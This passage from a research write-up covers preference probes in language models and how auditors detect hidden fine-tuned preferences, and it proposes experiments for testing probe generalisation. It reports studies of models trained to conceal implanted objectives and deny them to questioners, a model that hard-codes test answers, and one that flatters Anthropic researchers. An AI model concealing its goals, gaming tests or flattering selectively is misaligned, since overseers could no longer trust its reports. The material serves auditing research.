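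A follow-up on 200 runs examined what that token stores. Copying changed the choice about 84% of the time when both runs had the same two tasks. Changing the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" reduced this only to about 75%, so the token isn't just storing the letter of the answer. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced it to the roughly 31% mentioned earlier.

Gilg and colleagues infer that the token stores both the position of the chosen task and its identity. The evidence for position is stronger. Suppose Gemma chooses a cheese task over a stamp task in either order. A stored position would make it switch to the stamp task when the order changes, but a stored identity would keep it on the cheese task, so identity alone can't explain the 84%. Perhaps a stored position has less influence when it is paired with unfamiliar tasks. Some of the 31% could also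 be disruption, because the follow-up had no run in which the copied activation favoured the position Gemma had already chosen.

### Causal tests that would compare the routes

The map comes from Gemma without any implant, so it can't show whether the routes share a circuit, but it suggests where to intervene. To test this, an experimenter would implant the same preference in one model by all three routes and adjust their strengths until each raised the choice rate for cheese tasks by the same amount. Otherwise, a difference between circuits could result from a difference in implant strength.

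The experimenter could then copy activations from each implanted run into the original model. Suppose the original Gemma picks a stamp task over a cheese task, while the fine-tuned version picks the cheese task. Copying the fine-tuned activations at only the cheese task's tokens, at about layer 20, tests whether they lead the original model's later layers to favour that task. If the original model now picks the cheese task, the fine-tuned preference can work through computation that the model already had before fine-tuning. Repeating the test at each layer, with activations from both the fine-tuned and prompted runs, would show how early each route produces activations that the original model can use.

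Copying the activation at the end of the turn would be less informative than copying those at the task tokens. The end-of-turn activation seems to store mainly the position of the option already chosen, so the model could record its choice there in the same way even if the three routes made it value cheese in completely different ways. Copying the task-token activations also needs controls, such as activations from a model fine-tuned on unrelated harmless answers and from a prompt that mentions cheese without praising it. If those also made the original model choose cheese, the copied activations would be disrupting the choice or drawing attention to the task, not transferring a preference.

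Another test would find which layers each route depends on. The experimenter would stop all later tokens from attending to "You adore cheese" after a given layer in the prompted model, and switch off the LoRA after the same layer in the fine-tuned one. If the prompted preference survived when the statement was available only up to layer 15, but the fine-tuned preference needed the LoRA up to layer 30, the routes would depend on different parts of the network. Similar results would be less conclusive, because different circuits can occupy the same layers.

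Steering can test whether the preferences depend on a shared direction in the same way. Gilg and colleagues showed that the Assistant's preference vector changes the choices of prompted personas on Gemma, but they didn't test a fine-tuned persona on that model. If steering with this vector changed the choices of a prompted and a fine-tuned sadist equally, the two would at least share the later steps that respond to the vector. If it changed only the prompted sadist's choices, the next test would be to steer the fine-tuned model with a vector fitted to it. If that worked, it would suggest that fine-tuning had rotated the direction. If it also failed, the circuit might have changed, or the model might just have become harder to steer.

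## Finding a fine-tuned preference that the auditor does not know

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which preference they were looking for, but an auditor often doesn't. For example, a company might get a fine-tuned model from a supplier and want to know whether it favours particular products, without knowing which ones.

### Who a preference is hidden from

Whether a preference is hidden depends on what the observer can see. A user who sees only the replies may not know that the system prompt contains "You adore cheese", but anyone with the full transcript can read it. Neither a trained preference nor a steering vector appears in the transcript, although whoever runs the model can find the steering vector in the code that adds it. Reading the training data may reveal a trained preference, but not if the data never mentions the subject of the preference, as in subliminal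 learning.

A preference can also stay hidden because nobody raises the right subject. Talaei and colleagues call such a preference stealthy. Their owl model names the owl when asked for its favourite animal, but otherwise writes much like the original model. An auditor who thinks to ask about animals can easily find the preference.

### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model what it prefers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report preferences that came from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data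 included the choices but not the weights.

The models learned the preferences well. Weights estimated from their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Answers from the original models correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' answers weren't just guesses about what most buyers want. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

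Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because training them to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to state those weights. For an auditor, a bigger limitation is that the questions named the character, the kind of decision and the attributes. An auditor who didn't know that the model had special preferences when answering as Macbeth would have no reason to ask about them.

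Developers can also train a model not to report what it has learned. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to add things that reward models supposedly favour, such as unrequested film recommendations. The model readily revealed this objective when another model questioned it. The researchers then trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective, but it kept adding the film recommendations. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a preference is absent. A confession is more useful because the auditor can check it against the model's choices.

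### Confirming a suspicion is easier than making a discovery

An auditor who suspects that a model likes cheese can test this directly by giving the original and altered models the same 200 choices between a cheese task and another task. If the original picks the cheese task 50% of the time and the altered model picks it 65% of the time, the difference is about three standard errors.

An auditor who does not suspect a particular subject would have to repeat this test for every subject that might matter. Testing 1,000 subjects takes 400,000 choices, and for about three of those subjects, chance alone would produce a difference of at least three standard errors. The auditor could retest those subjects, but would still miss a preference for anything not on the list.

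### Scanning a pool of tasks with a preference probe

A preference probe could make the search cheaper. The auditor runs a large pool of tasks through both models, applies the original model's probe to both sets of activations, and computes for each task t

change(t) = w·x_altered(t) − w·x_original(t)

The auditor can use the tasks whose scores changed most to decide what to test with choices. Scoring a pool of 6,000 tasks takes only 12,000 runs, one per task for each model, and neither model has to write an answer. Fitting utilities from 15 comparisons per task would take 45,000 choices for each model. Gilg and colleagues describe utility probes as an efficient way to measure what a model values, to the extent that the probes generalise.

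Suppose a supplier has secretly trained a model to like cheese, and the median change across the pool is +0.3. Adding the same amount to every task's utility wouldn't affect any choice, so the auditor subtracts the median:

| Task | Original score | Altered score | Change | Change minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how Gruyère is made | 0.1 | 1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Plan a wine and cheese evening | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
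| Write a poem about Paris | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Solve a quadratic equation | 1.5 | 1.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The pattern is obvious in a table of four tasks, but it might not be in a pool of 6,000. If the changes for unrelated tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 140 of them will exceed the Gruyère task's +0.8 by chance, and the largest will be around +1.5.

Averaging over similar tasks solves this if the auditor groups them well. If 20 cheese tasks had an average change of +0.7, that average would be nearly eight standard errors above zero. But the 14 topics that Gilg and colleagues use are as broad as coding and fiction, and an average topic contains about 430 tasks. If all 20 cheese tasks fall in one topic, they raise its average by only 0.03, or less than two standard errors. The auditor would need much narrower groups, perhaps made by clustering the tasks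 with a text encoder.

No way of grouping tasks helps if the pool contains none on the relevant subject. If one request in 10,000 concerns cheese, a random pool of 6,000 has a 55% chance of containing no cheese tasks. For the pool to contain 20 on average, one request in 300 would have to concern cheese. A preference can also depend on something other than a task's subject, such as who is asking, and a pool of tasks without information about the user would not reveal it.

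The scan also depends on the original model's probe still working on the altered model. It did for the characters trained into Llama, but the sadist trained into Qwen showed that it may not always. Fine-tuning might rotate the relevant direction. The biography experiment by Gilg and colleagues was similar to this scan, and the target task usually came first. But they changed a sentence in the prompt rather than the weights, and they had made sure that the pool contained the target.

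### Comparing whole activations

The probe reduces the difference between two models' activations to a single number per task. An auditor can instead examine the whole difference, averaged over many texts:

δ = average of (x_altered − x_original)

Minder and colleagues (2025) found that δ often reveals the subject of narrow fine-tuning, which is training on data almost entirely about one topic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) add a multiple of δ to the altered model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, which can make it write about the subject of its training. A language model then compares these answers with those given without δ and guesses what the training taught. The logit lens is a quicker check that converts δ directly into words.

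Comparing whole activations could reveal a preference that the probe misses. The average change in the probe's score is w·δ, which can be zero even when δ clearly points towards cheese. But δ may not show whether the model now likes or dislikes cheese, because either kind of training data would mention cheese often. The auditor could therefore use δ to identify the likely subject of the preference and the probe to estimate its direction.

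### Distill to Detect

Talaei and colleagues look for hidden preferences in a model's output probabilities. Training a model to prefer owls also slightly shifts the probabilities of other words, even in unrelated conversations where it never mentions owls. Their method, Distill to Detect, tries to amplify these changes until they show up in the text.

The auditor starts with a frozen copy of the original model and attaches a "cartridge", a small set of trainable keys and values that every token can attend to, as if a few extra tokens came before the prompt. Training adjusts the cartridge so that the copy's probabilities for the next token y match the suspect model's on 5,000 ordinary instructions:

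loss = average of Σ P_suspect(y) log( P_suspect(y) / P_copy(y) )

A cartridge the size of 16 tokens is too small to reproduce everything that fine-tuning changed. According to Talaei and colleagues, it therefore captures the preference, which is the most consistent part of the change, and loses the scattered changes that kept the preference out of unrelated answers. For the owl model, the eight largest components of the change contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total variation.

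To measure detection, the researchers used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and looks for suspicious behaviour. They ran it 30 times on each model:

| Preference | Suspect model | With a cartridge | With a LoRA | With full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |

The LoRA and the fully trained copy also learned the preference for Fanta, but they had enough capacity to learn the suspect's tendency not to mention it in unrelated conversations. Larger cartridges had a similar weakness, and amplification declined above 16 tokens. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

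These rates are per session. If sessions are independent, an auditor with a 37% success rate will almost certainly name the right preference at least once in ten sessions. But the auditor may name wrong preferences in the other sessions, and can't tell which answer is right without already knowing it. Raising the rate per session is therefore useful even when an auditor can run many sessions. Talaei and colleagues also helped the auditors by rewriting Petri's instructions to make it look for biased preferences.

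The method may also work unusually well on these implants because Talaei and colleagues created each preference by training the model to behave as if it had a certain system prompt, and a cartridge acts much like a system prompt. Detection reached 100% for both preferences even when those prompts described an owl or Fanta without naming it. After further training on mathematics, Petri still detected the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions. But Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of implanting a preference may spread it over too many components for a small cartridge to capture.

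### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much wider range of implants in *AuditBench*. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a concern for animal welfare that leads the model to withhold information. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

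The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. This is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, without the chat format. Tools that used activations helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, which also used confessions as examples of what not to write, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

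Some of the failures came after a tool had found useful evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An auditor given a list of tasks from a preference probe could fail in the same way, because the auditor would still need to work out what the tasks have in common.

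A pool organised by subject could miss contextual optimism, another of the behaviours, in which models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat alone, and none of the tools that used activations helped. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

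### How the training method changes the difficulty

In *AuditBench*, the way a model was trained affected detection about as much as the choice of tool. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. The researchers hadn't matched the models for how strongly they showed their behaviour, which could explain some of this gap.

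Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters, to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever the conversation turned to food. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed it about equally often. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their trained behaviour in only 0.14% of answers on average.

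Detection rates still varied widely. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave the clearest results. They identified the behaviour in the trained models 41.1% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues also used those models as teachers, training students from a different model family on their answers. The oracles identified the behaviour in the students 16.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that implants are often easy to find because the data used to create them has an unnatural style. Students may not pick up that style because they learn from the teacher's ordinary answers.

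In the most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the preference data in a model's original post-training, so that it learned the behaviour along with everything else rather than in a separate round of fine-tuning. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in these models only 10.8% of the time. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret with the other tools too, though the logit lens was an exception for Italian food.

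Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning was a less reliable way to make detection harder. Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount of unrelated data weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed relevant and unrelated data in equal amounts and compared eight pairs of models using activation oracles. Detection became clearly harder in two pairs, became clearly easier in two and stayed about the same in four.

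These low detection rates may not apply to a preference probe. The activation oracles used activations on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, whereas a scan uses tasks that the model might like or dislike. If a trained preference affects a model's choice between an Italian recipe and a French one, the model's activations on those recipes should contain some trace of it, however that preference was trained. The scan would then depend less on the peculiarities of narrow fine-tuning, but only if the pool contained recipes and the probe could detect the trace. The public models from *The Model Organism Lottery* would be a good test, once researchers had confirmed that the preference for Italian food also affects choices between tasks.

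### From implants to preferences nobody planned

The results from *The Model Organism Lottery* weaken the common inference that a method that finds artificially implanted preferences would also find unintended ones. Unintended preferences probably come from broad training more often than from a few thousand documents on one subject, so they may be more like the behaviours learned during ordinary post-training, which were hard to find. This is uncertain because all of the models were small and even their most realistic behaviours were deliberate.

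Distill to Detect, the probe scan and the activation difference δ all need a version of the model without the preference for comparison. Such a version may exist for a supplier's fine-tuned model, but usually doesn't if the preference formed during a developer's main training. The auditor could compare the finished model with its base version, but so much changes between the two that an unwanted preference might be hard to pick out. If both versions have the preference, the comparison may show no change. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and the logit lens generally worked better with a comparison model than without one.

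In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied changes that fine-tuning may have caused by accident. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's willingness to help with 13 categories of harmful requests, such as violence and cybercrime. They then trained an additional adapter to make the models describe these changes. The adapter also worked on models and categories it hadn't been trained on.

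This is closer to an auditor's real problem than detecting an implanted preference for owls. But the changes came from fine-tuning, so the original model was available for comparison, and the questions specified the category to report on. The method can therefore help an auditor check whether a model has become more willing to assist with cybercrime, but it wouldn't reveal a preference the auditor hadn't thought to ask about. Any of these methods may also become less reliable if a developer trains a model to evade it.

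## How to test whether a preference probe generalises

An auditor can use a preference probe on a fine-tuned model only if the probe still works there, and success in an easier test doesn't guarantee that. "The probe generalises" can refer to at least five different results:

| What is new in the test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Tasks, from the same mix of topics | The probe can estimate utilities for more tasks of this kind without new choices |
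| Topics | The probe doesn't depend on recognising the topics in its training data |
| Personas | The score changes when a described character's preferences differ |
| Routes | The score follows a preference whether it comes from a prompt, new weights or a vector |
| Models | An auditor can reuse the probe without measuring choices on the new model |

A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe did well on held-out topics and followed statements about cheese, but it failed on the sadist trained into the model's weights (with a persona prompt also present).

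A researcher can apply a probe to a fine-tuned descendant of the original model without changing the probe's weights, because both models have the same layers and the same number of entries in each activation. Models from different families don't share a coordinate system, so the researcher first has to translate the probe's direction into the new model's coordinates.

### One preference list, three routes

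A limited search found no study that implants the same preferences by all three routes, matches their strength across routes and applies a probe trained only on natural preferences. The design below would do this on Gemma-3-27B, because researchers already know at which of its layers prompts and steering have an effect.

The experimenter first trains the probe on natural preferences and fixes its layer, token and ridge penalty. If the probe's layer or scale depended on the implanted data, the probe could appear to generalise better than it does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, which tested whether the effects of persona prompts on one model predict the effects on another, using 57 attributes and seven pairs of models. Some of the apparent transfer came from adjusting the predictions to data from the target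 model.

The experimenter then chooses 20 subjects about which Gemma is roughly neutral, such as cheese and astronomy, and writes ten tasks about each. For each subject, one implant makes the model like it and another makes the model dislike it, which gives 40 implants per route and 120 in total.

The next step is to match the strength of the implanted likings and dislikes. A liking might raise the choice rate for the subject's tasks from 50% to 80%, and a dislike might lower it to 20%. These shifts change utility by about +0.84 and −0.84. Aiming for 99% would be a mistake, because choice rates that close to the limit barely change with utility. With 400 choices, the standard error at 80% is two percentage points.

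The wording of a prompt can only change in steps, from "You quite like cheese" to "You adore cheese", so the experimenter should set the prompts first and match the other routes to them. Steering has an adjustable strength c, and a LoRA can have one too if the experimenter multiplies its update by a factor s:

W′ = W + sBA

If one route can't reach the target strength for some subject, the experimenter should drop that subject from all three routes and report the omission. Otherwise the routes would cover different preferences. The tasks used for matching should also differ from those used to test the probe.

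Implants that produce equal choice rates can still differ in other ways. Heyman and Vandeputte found that ordinary steering doesn't reproduce a prompt's pattern of effects across tokens. The experimenter should therefore also check whether each implant changed choices between unrelated tasks, since a LoRA that makes the model both like cheese and dislike poetry has implanted more than one preference.

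The test should also use the same fine-tuning method for every subject. In Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA could move activations towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. This difference may be partly because the direction came from models trained with LoRA, but it is still a good reason not to use LoRA for some subjects and full fine-tuning for others.

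To steer the model, the experimenter adds the vector to the task's tokens at about layer 20. The experimenter then applies the probe at the end of the user's turn at layer 32, because probing where the vector was added would be circular.

### Frozen probes and retrained probes

A low score for the frozen probe is hard to interpret without knowing how well any linear probe could have done, so the experimenter also trains a new probe in each condition. In the table below, N stands for no implant, P for prompts, F for fine-tuning and S for steering. N→P is the correlation r for a probe trained without implants and tested on prompted preferences. The number after the slash is the retrained probe's r, which serves as the ceiling.

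| Probe trained on | No implant | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | N→N | N→P / P→P | N→F / F→F | N→S / S→S |
| Prompts | P→N / N→N | P→P | P→F / F→F | P→S / S→S |
| Fine-tuning | F→N / N→N | F→P / P→P | F→F | F→S / S→S |
| Steering | S→N / N→N | S→P / P→P | S→F / F→F | S→S |

The first row is the main test of whether the natural probe detects fine-tuned preferences. If N→F is 0.10 and F→F is 0.80, the fine-tuned model's activations contain the preference but the natural probe misses it. If both are 0.10, the preference may not be linearly available at that layer, or the measured utilities may be too noisy. The other rows allow further comparisons, such as whether a probe trained on prompted preferences detects fine-tuned preferences better than the natural probe does.

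Each implanted cell would use the ten tasks about the implanted subject for each of the 40 implants, giving 400 scores and 400 utilities. Including the unrelated tasks would obscure the result, since their utilities should hardly change. Before pooling, the experimenter would subtract the unrelated tasks' median score and median utility under each implant, so that a shift affecting every task equally doesn't count.

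These r values should also be compared with the utility-correlation baseline, which is the correlation between the natural and implanted utilities. If the natural utilities of the target tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the implants add or subtract 0.84, this correlation is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.71), or about 0.51. A probe that detected none of the implants could therefore still reach 0.51.

To keep the retrained probes from simply learning which subjects are popular, the experimenter should train them on ten subjects, test them on the other ten, and then swap the two sets. The retrained probes also need about as many training examples as the frozen probe had, or the ceiling will be too low. Rerunning the unrelated tasks under the implants can supply most of these examples.

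### The closest existing experiment

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closest to this design in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They repeated the number-sequence experiment on small Qwen and Gemma models. The teacher was the model with a system prompt such as "You love cats", and the student was the same model with a LoRA trained on 10,000 of the teacher's sequences.

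The teacher vector is the average change in activations caused by the "You love cats" prompt, and the student vector is the average change caused by the LoRA, measured with a neutral prompt. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose as training continued, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

The shared direction also affected behaviour. Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the preference more often. Blank and colleagues also replaced the LoRA-trained model's component along that vector with the original model's, which removed more than half of the implanted preference. In this case, a prompt, a LoRA and a steering vector acted largely along one direction.

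But the LoRA learned to imitate outputs that the prompt had produced, so some similarity between the two is unsurprising. Training a LoRA on choices of cheese tasks, with no prompted teacher, would be a more independent test. For the same reason, the experimenter shouldn't build the steering vector from the prompt "You adore cheese". The finding also covers only some preferences and one kind of fine-tuning. The LoRA didn't learn preferences from the numbers for animals whose teacher vector couldn't steer the model, such as raccoons and giraffes. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the method didn't transmit preferences at all.

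They measured the models' stated preferences, didn't match the routes for strength, and didn't train a probe on natural preferences. Adding such a probe would be an easy next step, because their code is public and one of their two main models, Gemma-3-4b, is small.

### Controls

Before looking at the probe, the experimenter should check that each implant changes the model's choices. Each method of implanting a preference also needs a neutral version. For prompts, this could be a sentence that mentions cheese without praising it. For fine-tuning, it could be a LoRA trained on the same pairs of tasks, with the chosen task in each pair picked at random. For steering, it could be a random vector of the same length. These neutral versions measure how much the probe's score changes just from mentioning cheese or disturbing the network.

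Another control is to shuffle the targets by randomly reassigning the 20 subjects and recomputing the result. The cheese implant might then count as an implant for astronomy. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the probe would appear to succeed if its scores had no connection to the correct subject. All implants for one subject should be reassigned together, because their results aren't independent.

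Comparing a trained probe with random directions tests whether its results depend on the direction it learned. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) drew control probes from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe and applied them at the same layer. It also compared the trained probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

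This control is especially important when the result is a ranking. Suppose changing a sentence in the prompt moves the target task's activation ten times as far as any other task's, and the 49 other tasks move in unrelated directions. Along a random direction, the target's change will usually be either the largest increase or the largest decrease, so the target will rank first about 41% of the time even though the direction is unrelated to preference. If such changes move every target's activation in a similar way, a single random direction could by chance put nearly all of the targets first.

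A ridge probe predicts utilities, so a further check is whether its score changes by roughly the right amount, as well as in the right direction. Ridge regression shrinks predicted changes to about r² times their real size when the probe is well calibrated. For Gemma's r of 0.867, a real increase of 0.84 should therefore raise the score by about 0.63, which a random direction would match only by coincidence.

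Finally, the layer must stay the same throughout, unlike in the test on Llama's trained characters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used a better procedure for its 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. It picked the best layer for each dataset on one benchmark, then validated the six selected probes separately.

### How strong is 36 out of 40?

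The biography test, which changes only the last sentence of a character description, already has most of the features needed to test whether a preference probe generalises. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses 20 target interests, each in two different biographies, giving 40 comparisons. Each comparison ranks a pool of 50 tasks that the probe was not trained on. The probe ranked the target task first in 36 of the 40 comparisons, while random guessing would average 0.8.

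If the comparisons were independent, the probability of guessing at least 36 correctly would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁷. But the two comparisons for each target share an interest, a task and two versions of the final sentence, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. The results on Qwen suggest that they do, since both of its misses in 28 comparisons concerned the same target. If the 28 comparisons covered 14 targets in two biographies each, two randomly placed misses would have a 1 in 27 chance of falling on the same target.

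Under a cautious criterion, a target succeeds only if it came first in both biographies. The four misses on Gemma affect at most four targets, so at least 16 of the 20 succeeded. Even if each target had a full 1-in-50 chance of succeeding by guesswork, the probability of that many successes would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so guessing is not a serious explanation.

The dependence matters more for estimating how often the probe would succeed on new targets. A 90% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 96% with 40 independent comparisons, and about 70% to 97% with 20. Adding targets would narrow the interval, but adding a third biography for the same interests would provide little new information.

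One in 50 is also too easy a standard, because a probe that only recognised the subject of the changed sentence could do much better. If five tasks in the pool were about that subject, picking one of them at random would give about eight first places in 40. A random direction might do even better. Gilg and colleagues describe random-direction controls for steering and ablation, but not for this ranking. Applying a thousand random directions to the existing activations would show how unusual 36 first places is.

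### Four outcomes that a single score can confuse

Suppose an experimenter implants a liking for cheese, a dislike of it and a neutral mention of it, and the model's choices confirm utility changes of about +0.8, −0.8 and 0 for a task about Gruyère. The invented numbers below show how the frozen probe's score for that task might change. The last column gives the probe's r on several hundred unrelated tasks whose utilities did not change.

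| What the probe does | Liking | Neutral mention | Dislike | r on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the implant | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 | 0.85 |
| Repeats the old preferences | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| Responds to the topic | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.85 |
| Has lost its direction | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.05 |

As with the earlier statements about cheese, comparing the liking with the dislike separates the response to the preference (half the difference between the two changes) from the response to the topic (their average):

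- For the probe that follows the implant, these are 0.65 and 0.05.
- For the probe that responds to the topic, they are 0 and 0.6.

A real probe may well respond to both preference and topic. For example, changes of +0.9 and −0.1 would mean a preference response of 0.5 and a topic response of 0.4.

Testing the probe on unrelated tasks shows whether it still predicts the model's old preferences or no longer tracks preferences at all. In both cases it misses the new liking for cheese, but in the first it still ranks poems and maths problems correctly. If it fails on those too, a retrained probe can show whether the preference information is still available along another direction. If the retrained probe also fails, the implant may have damaged the model, or the information may no longer be linearly encoded at that layer.

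This comparison is only possible with narrow implants. A sadist persona changes preferences across the whole pool of tasks, so few tasks keep known, unchanged utilities. That is one reason the failure on Qwen's trained sadist is hard to diagnose, and one reason to test implants of single preferences before trained personas.

### Training on more than one persona

A probe trained only on the Assistant can use any feature that correlates with the Assistant's preferences. For example, if the Assistant likes maths, the probe could simply detect maths. If the training data also includes a persona that dislikes maths, detecting maths no longer fits all of the data, and the probe has to rely more on features that change with the persona.

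*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested whether probes generalise across personas by training them on one or more personas and applying them to a persona left out of training. The training set always contained 2,000 tasks, so with four personas each supplied 500. The average r was 0.49 with one persona, 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four. The share of variation that the scores account for therefore roughly doubled, from 24% to 50%, without any extra data. The last increase, from 0.67 to 0.71, is small for an experiment with 250 test tasks.

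Some of this gain could occur even if the probe didn't respond to the persona at all. Suppose every pair of personas has utilities that correlate at 0.30. The average of four personas' utilities would then correlate with a fifth persona's at

(4 × 0.30) / √(4 + 12 × 0.30) ≈ 0.44

A probe that only reproduced the average of its training personas' utilities would improve from 0.30 to 0.44 as the number of personas rose from one to four. That increase of 0.14 is more than half the observed increase of 0.22. The four-persona probe therefore needs a new baseline, the correlation between that average and the utilities of the persona left out.

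Training on more personas also raises the chance that one resembles the test persona. The probe trained on a villain predicted the sadist's utilities with an r of 0.68, whereas the one trained on the Assistant scored −0.16. The average score of single-persona probes includes poor matches like the Assistant, while a mixture of four personas will usually contain a close match. Comparing the mixture with the best single persona would show whether diversity itself helps.

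Researchers could also test whether a probe generalises across the ways a preference can arise, by training it on natural, prompted and steered preferences and testing it on fine-tuned ones. The test would need to use new subjects too.

### Persona coordinates

Another way to stop a probe from relying on accidental features is to give it fewer features. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried this with deception and sycophancy. For deception, they had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact-checker), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and ran principal component analysis on the averages.

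They then described each new answer by its position along the first few of these directions and trained a probe on those numbers instead of the full activation's thousands of entries. For both behaviours, these probes generally transferred better between datasets than ordinary ones, with the biggest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some did worse on the dataset they were trained on, which makes sense if the discarded information included cues that worked only there.

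Mahadik and Skapars also compared their coordinates with random subspaces and with principal components of the datasets. These controls matter because cutting thousands of features to a few can reduce overfitting, whatever the remaining features are. The experiments used only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and didn't test preferences.

Restricting a preference probe to a few persona coordinates might help with some kinds of transfer and harm others. The largest differences between a sadist and a mathematician probably involve broad dispositions, so these coordinates may capture much of what separates their preferences, and the probe could transfer better to new personas. But it could be unable to detect a single implanted taste, such as a liking for cheese, because such a taste is unlikely to be among the main differences between characters.

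### Carrying a probe to another model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a small version of the frozen-versus-retrained comparison. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: its developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

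These are the results for the distilled models. If someone draws one safe and one unsafe prompt at random, AUC is the chance that the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score, so guessing would give 0.5. The rotation is the angle between the two models' directions from safe to unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model | AUC of the distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
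|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The probes lost almost no performance, although the directions had rotated by more than 30°. On the chat models, AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, and the angle didn't predict the change. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The cosine between two models' preference directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old probe on the new model.

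The experiment is also a good example of how to choose a layer. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups and tested on each group after training on the other seven. He chose the layer each time using only those seven. He warns that his confidence intervals are too narrow because any two of the eight training sets share six groups. The same problem arises with 40 comparisons that share 20 targets.

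The base models' probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on new prompts from OR-Bench. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sounded harmful but were benign. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. An auditor who decides in advance that a preference score above 1.0 is suspicious could have the same problem, even if the probe still ranks tasks well.

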